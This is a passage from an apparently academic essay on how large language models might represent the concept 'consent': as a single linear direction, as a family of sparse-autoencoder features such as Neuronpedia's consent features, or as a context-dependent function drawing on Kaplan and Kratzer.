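Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims that people make under this name. One is that the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". Another is that a linear probe can read the concept, and the last is that adding a vector changes this concept and leaves the others alone. They prove that the claims are connected. For the first two the connection is easy to see. The model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each possible next word, and a word's probability is proportional to exp(λ · γ). Therefore

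log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

If the differences for all such pairs lie along one direction, projecting λ onto that direction gives the odds of the female word, up to a scale that depends on the pair.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" reports tests of 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, including past tense, plural, English to French, and country to capital. For each concept, the researchers averaged the differences between the vectors of many word pairs and checked whether a pair they had left out pointed the same way. The left-out pairs did so far more than random pairs for every concept except the step from a thing to one of its parts. When the researchers added the male-to-female vector to the model's internal state after "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king"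 dropped out of the top five.

None of the 27 concepts is a value word, and the results cover only the model's last layer. The results also depend on pairs of single-token words. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that this makes the method hard to apply to complex or context-dependent concepts, and they instead compute directions from differences between hidden states. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists Nguyen and Leng's results for truthfulness and honesty among the evidence for linear representations, along with other researchers' results for sentiment, political perspective and refusal.

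The emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are probably the best guide to what a consent direction would look like. For each emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues used stories on 100 topics, so that averaging would remove the topic and keep the emotion. A researcher could do the same with stories about consent in all four domains. Sofroniew and colleagues also steered with 35 of the directions. The more closely a direction's activation had tracked the model's preferences between activities, the more steering with it changed those preferences (r = 0.85). *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) studies several moral foundations, such as care and fairness, which are closer to value words than emotions are. It uses one probe direction for each foundation and compares the angles between them. But a study that starts with one direction per value can't confirm the one-variable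 view, because it assumes it.

The view can also allow for some differences between domains. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend the hypothesis to concepts that include narrower ones, using more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. In this geometry, the vector for "mammal" is roughly the vector for "animal" plus another vector at right angles to it. The vector for consent to surgery could similarly be a shared consent vector plus a medical one. However, Lee and colleagues cite critics who observe that even random vectors are nearly at right angles in a space with so many dimensions, so right angles alone are weak evidence of structure.

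### Does the hypothesis cover consent?

The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a model uses has a direction, is false. For example, Lee and colleagues describe models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version, that some concepts have directions, is hardly in doubt, but consent may or may not be one of them.

Failing to find a consent direction also wouldn't settle whether "consent" corresponds to one variable. In one of the survey's examples, researchers trained linear probes on a model of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62 to 75% of the time, whereas probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. The model represented the board linearly, but in different terms from those the researchers had first tried. Similarly, someone who finds no direction for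 "she consented" might find one for "he may go ahead".

This reply could be used to defend the one-variable view against any evidence, since there is always another description to try. Lee and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset each claim applies to. For consent, the dataset would have to include all four domains, and the probe would have to succeed in each. If each domain had the same number of cases, a probe that was wrong about every contract and right about everything else would still score 75% overall.

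The phrase "one direction" is also ambiguous. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, discuss a well-known study that found a single direction for refusing requests. Its researchers added the vector to hidden states, an operation in which its length matters, and also removed its direction from them, in which only its orientation matters. Yao and colleagues argue that these are claims about different mathematical objects, and that a probe is a third.

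The difference shows up in experiments. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tested a range of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average hidden states for the two classes, such as true and false answers, Σ describes how states vary within a class, I is the identity matrix, and λ is now just a number the researcher chooses. A large λ gives the plain difference of averages, while a smaller one discounts dimensions that vary a lot for other reasons. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, steering worked best closer to the difference of averages than probing did.

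The one-variable view allows a variable to have one direction for reading it and another for changing it. Suppose consent raises two dimensions of the hidden state, but formal language also raises the second. A good probe relies mainly on the first dimension because the second is noisier, while a push towards consent should raise both. Sadeghi and Becker show that, in the ideal case, each direction can be computed from the other if we know how the hidden states vary. The view would be harder to defend if either direction changed between domains. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that the directions that most promote a concept do change between contexts.

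### A core meaning that context fills in

Falkum (2015) describes a family of linguistic theories on which a polysemous word has a single meaning, as general as possible, and context supplies the rest. For example, people cut grass with a mower and cake with a knife, but "cut" may mean the same in both cases, since anyone who knows about lawns and cakes can work out the difference. Similarly, "consent" might mean only that someone agrees to something that needs their agreement. Readers would then learn what the person agreed to from the rest of the sentence, and use general knowledge to understand how such agreements work.

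This theory explains why "Ann consented to the scan and Bob to the cookies" sounds normal. It also explains why people understand new uses without learning a new sense. For example, someone reading for the first time about an actor consenting to an AI copy of her voice knows roughly what happened. In a language model, the core would correspond to u, and attention would add details from the surrounding text.

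Some uses of "consent" don't fit this view. In "The consents are in the blue folder", the word refers to signed forms rather than to agreement. The philosopher of language Vicente defends the hypothesis that people have one mental representation for all the senses of a polysemous word, but doubts that these senses always share a core. Some senses come from a chain of metaphors or metonymies (using a word for something closely connected, as with the forms), and the last sense in the chain may have little in common with the first. He also thinks that sharing some features may not be enough for one sense to activate another. The single representation could be a list of senses, so support for the hypothesis isn't necessarily support for a core meaning.

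### One concept, different rules

"Consent" could have a single meaning but different consequences in different situations, as "temperature" does. A temperature of 39°C is pleasant in a bath and a fever in a person, but the word means the same thing in both cases. Maya's change of mind stopped the operation but not the car sale. Perhaps the facts about her willingness were alike in both cases and only the legal rules differed. This account fits well with Sommers's experiments, in which American respondents judged deception similarly in medicine, sex and contract.

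Lee and colleagues' distinction between the formation of a representation and its use helps apply the argument to language models. Formation is whether the hidden state contains the concept in linear form, and use is what later computation does with it. A model could form the same representation of consent in every domain but use it differently, in which case different outputs would not be evidence of different concepts. For example, steering along u might lead the model to write that the surgeon may operate in a story about surgery, and that the buyer owes the price in a story about a car.

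The argument is stronger for the consequences of consent than for the conditions that make it valid. A patient whose doctor told her nothing about an operation hasn't given informed consent, so there may be no consent for a later rule to apply to. The defender's best reply is that agreement is one variable, information, capacity and pressure are others, and each domain combines them differently. This is coherent, but the single variable then represents agreement rather than valid consent. Someone checking whether a model can apply the rule "respect consent" would also have to find the rules for combining the variables.

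### What stays the same across contexts

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, provide some of the best evidence that part of a concept's representation persists when the context changes. They gave LLaMA3-70B a reverse dictionary task. Each prompt contained example descriptions paired with the right words, followed by a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the model had to supply the word. The main set contained 1,854 everyday objects. The model gave the right word 79.5% of the time with one example pair and 89.5% of the time with 24.

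The researchers took the hidden state just before the answer, in the second-to-last layer, and calculated the similarity between the states for every pair of objects. This gave a table of similarities for each set of examples. They measured the alignment between two tables as their rank correlation, which is 1 if both tables order all the pairs identically. Alignment with the table from 120 examples rose from 0.800 with one example in the prompt to 0.970 with 24. In tests that included 66 other models, those whose tables were closer to LLaMA3-70B's generally did better on other language and reasoning tasks (correlation 0.83).

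However, a stable pattern of similarities doesn't imply fixed directions. If a change of context rotated all the hidden states together, every concept's direction would change but every cosine similarity would stay the same. In the same way, turning a map upside down changes which way north points but not the distances between towns.

Xu and colleagues address this in their supplement. For each pair of objects, they took the vector from one object's state to the other's and measured its cosine similarity with the corresponding vector in a context with 120 examples. The average similarity rose from 0.840 with one example to 0.974 with 24. A large rotation would have made these numbers much lower, so the directions between concepts were stable as well as the distances.

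This stability may not extend to "consent". The contexts were different lists of example pairs, and the description of each object stayed the same. A comparable experiment would put the same definition of "consent" after different lists, which wouldn't show whether the word is represented the same way in a surgeon's story and a cookie banner. Agreement was also highest after many examples had made the task clear, and ordinary sentences don't come with such examples. Xu and colleagues caution that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

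The alignment results concern concrete objects. On 21,402 WordNet concepts, including verbs and abstract nouns, LLaMA3-70B's accuracy was only 71.6%, and the researchers suggest that abstract or complex concepts may be harder to infer from a description. They also predicted people's ratings of properties such as size, for example by placing each animal on a line from "ant" to "whale". The predictions were good, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and property. But the researchers drew a new line for every combination, so they didn't test whether one direction for size works for both animals and cities. The one-variable view of consent requires a single direction to work across contexts in this way.

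### The meaning a model stores before context

Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, studied the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before it processes any context. They used RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model that, unlike most chat models, reads text in both directions. Its vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, each with a vector of 768 numbers. They sorted these vectors by similarity into 200 clusters and inspected each one. They set aside 74, mostly symbols and word fragments, and listed 67 that clearly grouped words by meaning, including clothing, family relations and military terms.

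They then checked the clusters against people's ratings of words on five measures. In one cluster, which contained words like "horrible" and "disgusting", about 79% of the rated words were in the three least pleasant of eight bands, compared with 18% of all rated words. For each cluster, they drew 100,000 random sets of the same size to test whether chance could explain such a pattern.

| Measure | Clusters with an unusual distribution, out of 200 |
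|---|---|
| Concreteness | 60 |
| Age at which people learn the word | 36 |
| Pleasantness | 27 |
| Iconicity (the word's form resembles its meaning) | 9 |
| Taboo | 6, of which 2 were sampling errors |

Seventy-three clusters were unusual on at least one measure. Grindrod and Grindrod warn that a cluster may reflect something that only correlates with the measure, and they are sceptical of the result for iconicity. Still, the results are strong evidence against meaning eliminativism, the view that words have no stored meaning and get all of it from context. If other models are similar, the vector for "consent" probably contains some information about the word's meaning before the model processes the context that shows whether the text is about surgery or website cookies.

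That stored information may cover more than one sense. Grindrod and Grindrod labelled the cluster containing "orange", "chocolate", "purple" and "tomato" "colours and flavours". The single vector for "orange" presumably reflects both the colour and the fruit, and the vector for "consent" could combine several senses in the same way.

These vectors also don't show what later layers do with the information. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the starting vector remains in the sum unless a later update cancels it. If that were enough to show that a word has one variable, homonyms such as "bank" would have one too, because the starting vector of "bank" is the same whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. The one-variable view needs evidence that later layers use the shared part of "consent" to compute who may do what.

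### Is the core too thin?

A patient who signs a consent form without reading it hasn't given an autonomous authorisation, but a contract may well bind a customer who clicks "I agree" without reading the terms. Both have agreed in the most general sense, so a core that covers both cases doesn't distinguish them, and a model with only this core couldn't apply the rule "respect consent" correctly.

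A defender of this view can answer, as with temperature, that a variable doesn't need to decide cases alone. The core meaning of "consent" can also include more than agreement. A variable that matched how Sommers's respondents judged threats and lies would distinguish many cases in several domains.

A richer core meaning, though, would include parts that don't apply to every use of the word. If the stored meaning of "consent" includes the right to withdraw, the model has to leave that part out when Maya agrees to buy a car. If it did this with a few fixed settings, one for permission and one for binding agreements, the result would look much like a family of senses.

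## The view that a value word corresponds to a family of features

According to the family view, a model represents each sense of "consent" with its own feature or small group of features, and context determines which are active. In a story about a surgeon and a patient, a feature for medical permission would be active at the word "consent". In the terms of sale for a used car, a feature for binding agreement would be active instead.

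This view is attractive mainly because each feature can stand for a whole set of rules. Once the feature for medical permission is active, later layers can treat the permission as something the patient can withdraw. If the feature for binding agreement is active instead, they can treat Maya's obligations as unchanged when she changes her mind about the car. A model with a single variable for agreement would have to combine it with other variables to work out these consequences. Separate features also use little of the model's capacity, since superposition lets it represent so many of them.

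The family could have separate features for permission and commitment rather than one for each domain. The features can also resemble one another, so a defender of this view can accept that medical and sexual consent have something in common. New uses, such as an actor's consent to an AI copy of her voice, are harder to explain, because the model has to use the nearest existing feature or blend several.

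### Do features follow senses?

PS-Eval, a test of ambiguous words by Minegishi and colleagues, bears directly on the family view. It uses 1,112 pairs of sentences, and the two sentences in each pair share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. The examples printed in the paper are ordinary words, not value words.

The experiment used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state, and pairs of sentences that share a word. The hidden state at the shared word in each sentence was passed through a sparse autoencoder to find the most active feature. A pair in which the word has the same meaning counts as correct if the most active feature is the same in both sentences, and a pair in which the word has different meanings counts as correct if the feature differs. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

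Minegishi and colleagues conclude that accuracy levels off at about 64 features per dimension of the hidden state, but the evidence for this is weak. At layer 4, accuracy rose from 60.1% with 8 features per dimension to 66.7% with 64, then fell to 65.8% with 128, a drop of about ten pairs. At layer 6, accuracy was still rising at the largest size, from 65.5% to 66.9%.

They also tested dictionaries that other researchers had published, for GPT-2 small and two other models.

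| Model | Same meaning, same top feature | Different meanings, different top features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 38% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 32% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 30% | 52% |

Even in GPT-2 small, the top feature stayed the same in 62% of the pairs with different meanings. In Gemma-2-2B, the top feature changed in 30% of the pairs with different meanings and in 26% of the pairs with the same meaning, so a change of feature is almost no evidence of a change of meaning. This matters for "consent" because several of the consent features discussed below come from dictionaries for Gemma 2 models.

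To see what the top features represent, Minegishi and colleagues multiplied each feature's vector by the matrix that turns the model's last hidden state into scores for the next token. This gives a list of tokens that the feature promotes, or makes more likely to come next. The results for "space" fit the family view well. In a sentence about astronauts, the top feature promoted "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". In "The space between his teeth", it promoted "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated", but also "shuttle".

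The other two examples are less convincing. For "save", one sentence is about saving time and the other is about someone who saves family photographs in a drawer. The feature for the photographs sentence promoted "Cache", and the researchers interpret it as being about saving data, which isn't what the sentence means. For "ball", one sentence is about a dance and the other is about a ball that rolls into a pocket. The feature for the dance sentence promoted "oons", "istics" and "park", which complete the words "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark", so it seems to track the letters of the word rather than dancing.

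The test is also limited because it looks only at the most active feature, which would matter a great deal for "consent". A model might have one strong feature for "consent" and weaker ones for medical permission and cookie notices. The top feature would then be the same in every domain, and PS-Eval would miss the family. The researchers also acknowledge the opposite problem, that the top feature sometimes reflects something unrelated to meaning.

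PS-Eval also gives some evidence about where a model separates senses. The share of different-meaning pairs whose top features differ, called specificity, increased from about layer 6. Within layer 4, specificity was much higher for the attention output than for the feed-forward output or the hidden state after the layer. This fits the idea that attention brings in the context that determines a word's sense.

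High specificity alone proves little, though. If a dictionary of 24,576 features activated a random feature each time, it would almost never activate the same feature twice, so its specificity would be nearly 100% but its accuracy would be 50%. Features of the attention output did worse on a measure that rewards using the same feature for the same meaning, so part of their high specificity may be noise. The autoencoders also reproduced the hidden states less accurately in deeper layers, which could make the top feature less stable there.

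Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, look at more than the top feature. For each of several concepts, they listed the 80 hidden-state dimensions and the 80 dictionary features with the highest average activation. In Gemma-2-2B, four parts of speech shared about 38% of their top dimensions but only about 18% of their top features in a dictionary of 16,000 features, and less in a dictionary of 65,000. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how well a unit's activation strength distinguishes concepts. For 14 categories of encyclopaedia entry, the average score was 0.405 for the dimensions, 0.621 for the smaller dictionary and 0.680 for the larger one.

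Dictionaries separate concepts better than raw hidden states do, but concepts still share many features. A shared feature can distinguish concepts by how active it is. For example, a consent feature might typically have an activation of 2 in cookie notices and 6 in hospital forms. Someone who only recorded which features were active would miss this difference and count the two senses as one.

### Consent features in public dictionaries

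Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the features of published dictionaries, has many features whose labels mention consent. For each feature, it lists the tokens the feature promotes most and the feature's activation density, which is the percentage of tokens in a sample of text that activate it. The table shows some of these features, with shortened labels.

| Feature | Model and layer | Label | Top promoted tokens | Density |
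|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia 7573 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 0 | The word "consent" | "/", "A", "..." | 1.562% |
| Neuronpedia 2359 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 1 | The term "consent"; ethical approval | "consent", "insure", "insuring" | 0.565% |
| Neuronpedia 7447 | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | The concept of consent | "consent", "decree", "authorizing" | 0.024% |
| Neuronpedia 257 | Gemma-2-27B, layer 34 | Consent and consensual topics | "consens", "consenting", "voluntary" | 0.048% |
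| Neuronpedia 11772 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 33 | Informed consent and ethical approval in research | "consent", "consents", "permission" | 0.715% |
| Neuronpedia 10592 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | Informed consent and rights in medicine | "consent", "cons", "consenting" | 0.132% |
| Neuronpedia 23189 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | Cookies and user consent on websites | "opt", "opting", "Privacy" | 0.028% |
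| Neuronpedia 2049 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | User consent and personal data | "cookies", "cookie", "tracking" | 0.224% |
| Neuronpedia 15291 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 10 | Non-consensual relationships and sexual violence | "calitate", "NgModule", "withOpacity" | 0.438% |
| Neuronpedia 6025 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | Sexual consent and social norms | Underscore, asterisk, "actually" | 0.342% |
| Neuronpedia 34914 | Gemma-2-9B-IT, layer 9 | Legal consent or agreement in written documents | "Agreement", "agreed", "agree" | 0.018% |
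| Neuronpedia 25811 | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | User agreements and consent | "hereby", "Sponsor", "indemn" | 0.115% |
| Neuronpedia 15741 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | Offers and contractual agreements | "language", "wording", "words" | 0.143% |

The earliest layers have features for the word, and later layers have features for research, medicine, websites and sex. Most of these features come from different models or layers, so although they look like a family together, they aren't a family inside any one model.

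The best evidence is the pair from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, since medical consent (10592) and cookie consent (23189) are features of the same dictionary. Even here, the promoted tokens suggest another explanation, because the medical feature promotes "consent" while the cookie feature promotes "opt" and "Privacy". Perhaps 10592 is a general consent feature labeled as medical because many of the texts that activate it are medical, and 23189 responds to website notices in general. A researcher could check this by giving the model a cookie banner that contains "consent". If 10592 is active there too, the pair consists of a general feature and a topic feature, not two senses of consent.

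The contract sense has no equally clear candidate. Feature 34914 comes closest by its label, but it promotes forms of "agree", not "consent". Its second label is "unless required by applicable law or agreed to", which is standard wording in the Apache software licence, so it may mostly respond to licence notices in computer code. Feature 25811 promotes words from the small print, such as "hereby" and "Warranty". Another Neuronpedia feature from the same dictionary has the label "instances of agreement or consent", but it promotes "indemn" and "agreement" and is active on 0.007% of tokens. One possible reason for the lack of a clear candidate is that people usually "agree" to terms of sale. A search for labels containing "consent" would then miss the right feature even if the model had one.

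The labels are unreliable because other language models write them. One of feature 2049's three labels mentions user consent, while the other two mention only cookies and data. On Neuronpedia, the label of a feature in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B refers to consent, ethics and privacy, but the feature promotes "Manual", "handbook" and "README". The label of feature 6655, in layer 21 of the same model, refers to consent in legal and health contexts. That feature promotes "Cons", "Constellation" and "consum", so it probably has more to do with spelling than with law or health.

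Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes one feature that is active on the word "growing" in the third sentence of *Moby-Dick*. The feature's label is about physical force and effort, but Grindrod found that the texts that activate it most are mainly about parts of the body, such as flexing knees and eyes fluttering shut.

Density is another check on a feature's label. Feature 2359 is active on 0.565% of tokens, or about one in 177. If it were active only on "consent", the word would have to appear about twice on every page of ordinary text, so the feature must also be active on many other words, perhaps weakly. It is more than twenty times as dense as the general consent feature in GPT-2 small (0.024%), although the two figures come from different samples of text. The layer-0 feature is active on 1.562% of tokens, so its label is even less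 likely to describe it completely.

A feature's promoted tokens show what it would do if it acted directly on the model's output, but an early feature mostly acts through later layers. The noisy tokens listed beside feature 15291 in layer 10 therefore don't show that its label is wrong. A feature can also promote "consent" without representing anything about consent. One Neuronpedia feature promotes "permission", "complicity", "blessing", "help" and "consent", which all fit between "with the" and "of", so it may only help the model complete that phrase.

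Some features correspond better to the conditions for valid consent than to domains such as medicine or sex. Neuronpedia's feature 15770, from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, promotes "explained", "warned" and "informing", which suggests disclosure. A healthcare feature on Neuronpedia promotes "surrogate", "proxy" and "wishes", which suggests decisions for patients who lack capacity. Feature 257 promotes "voluntary" and "willingly". If one model had features like these in a single layer, they might form a family, but its members would be components of consent, and several could be active at once. A medical case and a sexual case could then both activate the feature for willingness but differ in their activation of the one for information.

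All these dictionaries are also fairly small by current standards. Most in the table have about 16,000 to 49,000 features. For its newer Gemma 3 models, Google provides dictionaries of up to a million features, and Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* generally recommends those with 64,000 or 256,000. A larger dictionary might contain the missing contractual feature. It might also contain separate features for consent to surgery, dental treatment and blood tests, and it would be unclear whether these were senses or just narrower topics.

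### How a dictionary can hide what the senses share

Even if a search found one clean feature for each domain in a single dictionary, the model could still represent consent with a direction common to all of them, as a small calculation shows.

Let s, m and w be vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. The vector s is the shared consent direction, m is medicine and w is websites. Suppose the hidden states at "consent" are

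medicine: x₁ = 0.6s + 0.8m

websites: x₂ = 0.6s + 0.8w

Both states have length 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, all of which comes from the shared direction.

A dictionary with separate features for s, m and w can reproduce both states exactly. At "consent" in a medical text, the shared feature has an activation of 0.6 and the medical feature 0.8, for a total of 1.4. A dictionary with one merged feature along x₁ and another along x₂ can also reproduce both states exactly, but only one feature is active at a time, with an activation of 1.0.

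Training penalises the sum of the activations, so the dictionary learns the merged features. It would also learn them if training limited the number of active features, because one merged feature does the job of two separate ones. A researcher who inspected the dictionary would find a feature for medical consent and a feature for website consent that are never active together, and might well take this as support for the family view. Yet the model has a shared direction, and all its behaviour involving consent might depend on that direction.

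The features' vectors still contain the shared part, so their cosine similarity is 0.36. With four domains of the same form, the average of the four merged vectors would have a cosine similarity of about 0.83 with s. Comparing the vectors of features 10592 and 23189 in Llama-3.1-8B would therefore be a useful first step that takes little compute. It wouldn't be enough, because the shared part could represent the word "consent" or formal language rather than the concept of consent.

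More varied texts don't necessarily solve the problem. If the researcher adds hospital texts in which nobody consents, with the state 0.8m, the dictionary can have one feature for hospitals without consent and another for medical consent, and still no shared feature. But this takes two features per domain, or eight for four domains, while a shared feature plus one for each domain takes only five. A small dictionary might therefore have the shared feature and a large one might not, even though the model is the same.

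Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several narrow features in place of a broad one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general, even though the model may rely on the general category. *Tree SAE* (2026) adds that larger dictionaries make splitting worse. This is a serious problem for counting a word's senses by enlarging the dictionary, because the sparsity penalty can cause further splitting even when the word has no further senses.

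Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the broad feature exists but has gaps. In the example *Tree SAE* uses, a feature for female names becomes inactive on "Lily" because another feature specialises in that name. In the toy case, suppose that some texts mention consent without specifying a domain and have the state 0.6s. The dictionary then gains a "general consent" feature along s, but the merged features still activate in its place on medical and website texts, so it is inactive on consent to surgery and consent to cookies. If feature 7447 in GPT-2 small were inactive on cookie notices, the cause could be absorption and not a difference of sense.

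*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives a proof by Chanin and colleagues that absorption can lower the penalty without affecting accuracy. Let w₁ and w₂ be directions of length 1 at right angles, and suppose the second occurs only when the first does, as medical consent occurs only where there is consent. Separate features and a merged feature both reconstruct the state w₁ + w₂ perfectly. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 with separate features, but with a merged feature it is the length of w₁ + w₂, which is √2, or about 1.41.

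The review also reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 in a broad comparison of dictionaries, with higher rates in larger and sparser ones. Probes are used to determine where the broad feature should be active, so probe errors affect these rates. The rates are still high enough that a missing or patchy general feature for consent is weak evidence against the one-variable view.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for spreading one meaning over several features. Matryoshka autoencoders divide the features into nested groups and require the smaller groups to reproduce the hidden state without the rest, which encourages the features in the smallest group to be general. If the model has a direction shared by the senses of "consent", such a dictionary would be more likely to have a feature for it. But a method that rewards general features could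 also produce one for "consent" just because the senses share a word.

The term "feature family" can also mislead, because *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses it for features that tend to be active together. On the family view of "consent", the features for different senses are mostly not active together, since medical permission and cookie consent rarely occur in the same sentence.

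An intervention would settle the matter. If medical and cookie consent have their own features, suppressing the medical one should impair how the model handles consent to surgery but not consent to cookies. The results of Fereidouni and colleagues suggest how to do this. They tried to make models lose one category while keeping the others, by changing either dictionary features or the raw dimensions of the hidden state. Dictionary features worked better in only 19 of 40 comparisons when they set the relevant units to zero, but in 38 of 40 when they reduced each activation according to how typical it was of the unwanted category. Categories often share features, so switching a consent feature off completely could damage more than one sense even if the model distinguishes them.

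### Are meanings built from parts?

The family view says that different senses of a word have different features. A stronger view, which Grindrod calls the feature composition view, holds that meanings are made of features. On this view, "king" might consist of *masculine*, *royal*, *leader* and *head of family*, each to some degree. Context could add or remove features, so that "lion" in "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday" loses *dangerous* and gains *cuddly*. "Consent" might likewise consist of *agreement*, *permission* and *willingness*, with *informed* added in a hospital and *binding* in a contract.

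Grindrod uses an analogy to answer one argument for this view, that features must be the parts of a hidden state because an autoencoder reproduces the state by adding them together. Suppose we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips. Many strips would be identical, and we could reassemble many words from a common stock. The strips would be parts of the printed words but not of their meanings. Similarly, two different sets of features reproduced the same states exactly in the toy case, so they can't both be the unique parts of the meaning.

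The analogy isn't perfect, because strips of paper don't mean anything, while many features are easy to interpret. Steering with features also changes what a model writes about, which is hard to explain if they are arbitrary slices. Grindrod accepts that interpretability counts in favour of the feature composition view, but argues that the features that dictionaries contain don't look like basic meanings. A random sample from Gemma-2-2B included features for salt, air conditioning systems, and aviation regulations and pilot credentials. For "growing" in *Moby-Dick*, the strongest of the four main features was one for forms of "grow". A feature for the word "consent" would likewise explain little about what makes up the concept of consent.

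Larger dictionaries seem to make this worse. Grindrod describes a small dictionary with five features, for circles, squares, red, blue and green. A larger one can have six, one for each combination of shape and colour, so a blue square activates one feature rather than two. The larger dictionary is sparser, but "blue square" is less basic than "blue". Matryoshka dictionaries partly counteract this, but a sample of their features that Grindrod examined still included very specific ones, such as one for histopathological staining, alongside others for punctuation and computer code.

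Grindrod also considers the philosopher Jerry Fodor's older objection to definitions. If *coloured* is part of the meaning of "red", we should be able to remove it and keep the rest. But whatever distinguishes red from other colours seems to be a colour already, so removing *coloured* leaves nothing meaningful. The puzzle is stranger for features because they come in degrees, and it isn't obvious what "king" would mean with half the usual amount of *royal*.

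The objection seems weaker for "consent". Removing the medical part from consent to surgery leaves permission to do something, removing the consent leaves surgery, and both make sense. Degrees of consent are also less odd, since Sommers's respondents had no apparent difficulty rating consent from 0 to 100. But if *permission* is one part of consent itself, it is hard to say what the other parts would mean without it.

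Grindrod prefers holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Language models place words with similar meanings near one another, so "consent" would get its meaning partly from being closer to "permission" than to "decree". On this view, features are items in the network on a par with words, not the atoms from which words are built. A defender of the family view can accept all of this, because the family view requires several stable representations of consent, whether those are parts of a meaning or neighbours in a network.

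Holism, however, needs the number of features to be countable. This is a problem for both holism and the family view, because features are directions in a continuous space, and there are always more directions between any two. Grindrod answers that most of the directions in between probably mean nothing. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet has neighbouring features for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, but we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between them.

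That answer is convincing for people but less so for consent. Consent to share medical records for research falls between consent to treatment and consent to data processing, and its position between them changes if the records contain a genome or the hospital sells them to a company. If a model represents each of these cases differently, and the differences affect what it writes, a short list of features won't describe its representation of consent well.

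## The view that a value word corresponds to a function of context

According to the function view, a model computes what "consent" involves from the rest of the text, so it doesn't need a ready-made feature for consent to share medical records with a drug company. It can do the same for cases absent from its training texts. This is attractive because new kinds of consent keep arising. Philosophers and linguists have developed several versions of the idea for other words, and Grindrod (2026) argues in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* that language models embody their own version.

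### Fixed rules with changing results

The standard example is "I". Fred and Wilma say different things when each of them says "I am tired", although the word means the same in both mouths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with a distinction from the philosopher David Kaplan. The content of "I" is what it contributes on a particular occasion, here Fred or Wilma. Its character is the linguistic meaning that stays constant, which works as a rule from contexts to contents:

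character of "I": context → the speaker in that context

"Consent" could have a character too, with the domain as the relevant part of the context:

character of "consent": domain → agreement that meets the domain's validity conditions

In medicine, the rule returns agreement by a patient who is informed, competent and free from pressure. In contract law, it returns words or conduct that a reasonable person would take as agreement. The word "consent" would then have the same character but different contents when applied to Maya's operation and to her car purchase.

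The comparison with "I" is imperfect, because the domain of "consent" doesn't depend on who is speaking or where. A customer in a car showroom who says "My sister consented to the operation" is talking about medical consent. Wilma has to change "I" to "he" when she reports what Fred said about himself, but a lawyer can repeat a surgeon's "She consented" word for word. If "consent" has a hidden parameter, the subject matter determines its value. This suits language models because they can read the subject matter from the text.

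The linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "must" and "can" is a closer match. Kratzer (1977), in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, argues that both words express a relative notion. Something must be so in view of the law, say, or in view of what we know. She defines the words through logical consequence and compatibility. If F is the set of statements that the context supplies, then roughly:

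"must p" is true if p follows from F

"can p" is true if p is compatible with F

"Maya must pay" may follow from contract law, and "Maya must be at home" may follow from the fact that her lights are on. "Must" has the same meaning in both sentences, and only F, the set of premises that the context supplies, differs. For "consent", F would contain the rules of the domain, such as medicine, sex, contract or data protection. "Maya consented" would mean that she agreed and that her agreement met every condition in F, so the word would have one meaning in all of these domains.

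Kratzer spends the second half of the paper on a flaw in these definitions. Everything follows from a contradiction, so if F contains one, "must p" is true whatever p is. She revises the definitions step by step to avoid most of the consequences. "Consent" has a similar problem where domains overlap. Suppose medical rules require a relative to agree before an unconscious patient's records are shared, and data protection rules require the patient to agree. If F contains both sets of rules, nobody can consent. The function therefore needs a way to rank or combine rules as well as a parameter for the domain.

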